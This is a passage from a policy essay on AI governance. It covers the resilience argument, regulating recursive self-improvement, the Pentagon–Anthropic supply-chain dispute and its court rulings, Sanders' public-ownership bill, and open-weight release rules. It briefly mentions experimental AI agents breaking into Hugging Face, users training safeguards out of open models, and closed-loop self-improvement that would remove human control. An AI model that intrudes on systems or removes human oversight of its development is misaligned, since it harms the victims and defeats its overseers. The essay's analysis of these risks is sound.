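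In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani when the three announced a new research group. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, the ability to withstand harm whoever causes it, to become central to managing AI's risks. Ways to build resilience include fixing old software, keeping backups, and checking orders at companies that make DNA.

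Kapoor and colleagues argue that many of the industry's critics share its executives' mistaken belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. As a result, they say, these critics focus on slowing capability down. But the researchers grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become the goal.

Narayanan is also willing to regulate one kind of development, a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. In a September post, he argued that even if AI automated 100% of research tasks, people would still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. A closed loop would remove it, and he thinks that loop is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. On this point he is surprisingly close to Amodei, who wants a speed limit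 that rules out full recursive self-improvement.

They disagree more about how near the danger is. Narayanan notes that AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, but the benefits to their software's users remain unclear. When his group tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also skeptical about recursive self-improvement. Results like these can go out of date within months, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly.

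*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. The summer's break-ins are a better argument against it. Slow adoption didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were part of an experiment and nobody had adopted them for anything. A model that can act on the internet can cause harm before institutions such as hospitals have reorganized to use it.

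Resilience would have helped there too, since better-defended systems are harder for both people and models to break into. It is worth funding even if nobody ever slows AI down. But replacing vulnerable software across an economy takes years, so people who want resilience have some reason to want pacing as well.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Democratic control could concentrate power over AI instead of spreading it as intended, because a government that can stop a training run can also threaten to stop one for its own purposes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent test of how an American administration treats a developer that refuses its demands.

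Anthropic sold Claude to the military but barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such terms, and Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

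The department had also designated Anthropic a risk under a second law, and the courts disagreed about the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish the government's critics. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which suggested it had little real fear of sabotage.

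On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

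In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, also criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

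The Pentagon has a fair democratic argument. Voters elected the president, not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so it is odd for a company to decide which lawful uses of AI to allow the military. An army can also reasonably refuse to rely on software that might not work as commanded. But the Pentagon could have addressed both concerns by choosing another supplier. Instead, it declared Anthropic a security risk, which also affected what other contractors could use. Judge Lin concluded that the aim was to make an example of the company.

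Hegseth relied on laws about government purchasing, so the case isn't direct evidence of how a safety regulator would behave. But a regulator could have even more leverage. If every frontier model needed its approval, it could hold up a model until the developer dropped its limits on surveillance, and claim the delay was about safety. An administration could also use a safety agency to punish caution, as President Trump threatened to do with other powers (see section 6).

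Bostrom argues that a moratorium that exempted national security would move AI work from companies to the military, with less transparency and a higher risk of an AI-assisted coup. He also thinks enforcing a ban worldwide might require controls that push the world towards totalitarianism.

These are serious objections to giving one official wide discretion. They are weaker as objections to all public control, because a few executives already hold concentrated power over AI, and the public can't vote them out. Legislators could reduce the danger in several ways:

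- Keep the officials who approve models separate from those who buy AI for the military or the police.
- Let the regulator stop a model for stated safety reasons, but not dictate its opinions or require a developer to allow particular uses.
- Apply the same safety rules to military projects, with inspectors who have security clearance and report to Congress.
- Give developers a quick hearing before a judge, with the burden of proof on the government.

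The last of these depends on the courts, and two courts have just reached opposite conclusions about much the same conduct. Clear limits in the statute would protect a developer more than a general right to sue.

### Public ownership

Public ownership would go further than regulation. A regulator mostly reacts to what a company proposes, but an owner with enough votes can choose the directors and decide what the company does.

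Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a version of this in June 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, reports that his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares into a public fund under an independent commission. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and produce hundreds of billions of dollars a year for direct payments to Americans and programs such as health care, education and housing. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes in companies overlook their "civic dividends".

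Owning half of a company's stock wouldn't necessarily give the government half of the control. At Anthropic, for example, the founders and a trust hold much of the control (see section 1). If the government received ordinary shares, it might get part of the profits without being able to stop a training run. Sanders's bill would need to specify what voting rights the public's shares carry.

Somin (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that seizing half of AI firms' stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. He also thinks it would give the government dangerous control over a vital industry. Courts might still strike down the measure if it were called a tax.

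The conflict of interest is at least as worrying. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, points out that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. It would also have less reason to slow them down. If a strict safety rule cut the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 per American. A politician who proposed the rule would be asking voters to accept smaller checks.

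The fund could avoid this by gradually selling its AI shares and buying a mix of other investments. Payments would then depend much less on the AI industry, but the public would lose whatever control the shares had brought. If control is the aim, the fund's commission should have no role in safety regulation. Commissioners would need fixed terms, so that a president couldn't dismiss them for refusing an order, and the fund would have to publish how it voted its shares. It would also need a rule against giving the military or the police special access to the companies' models. Even then, the government would be regulating companies in which it owned shares. Regulating them without owning shares seems a safer way to get most of the same control.

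### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly protect against governments and companies that want to control AI, because neither can switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Outside researchers can study these models without a developer's permission, and businesses that depend on them don't have to worry that a supplier will change its terms. Hugging Face's engineers relied on an open-weight model to investigate the summer's attack (see section 4).

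Rules on training could make open-weight models very hard to release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can promise to monitor users, block misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but a developer that publishes the weights can't, and users can train the safeguards away. If a regulator asked for a safety case covering everything people might later do with the model, an open-weight developer would probably fail. Strict liability for other people's modified versions could have the same effect.

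The threshold determines how many models this affects. A rule that applied only to the few most capable models would exempt most open-weight models at first. But the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones (see section 11), so they would soon reach any fixed threshold of capability or compute. A threshold that moved with the frontier would avoid this, though it would also exempt models that might still be dangerous.

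Delaying the release of a powerful model's weights might work better than banning it. The developer could first offer the model on its own servers, watch for misuse, and publish the weights some months later if neither testing nor use had revealed anything alarming. Companies could use the time to fix weaknesses the model had exposed in their software. A few months of repairs would not be enough for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the regulator would have good reason to forbid the release of its weights.

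An American rule would not bind the Chinese companies that build many of the best open-weight models. If it stopped only American releases, people would download Chinese models instead. This is a reason to reserve bans on release for the most dangerous abilities, where other governments might agree to them, and to prepare for other abilities to spread.
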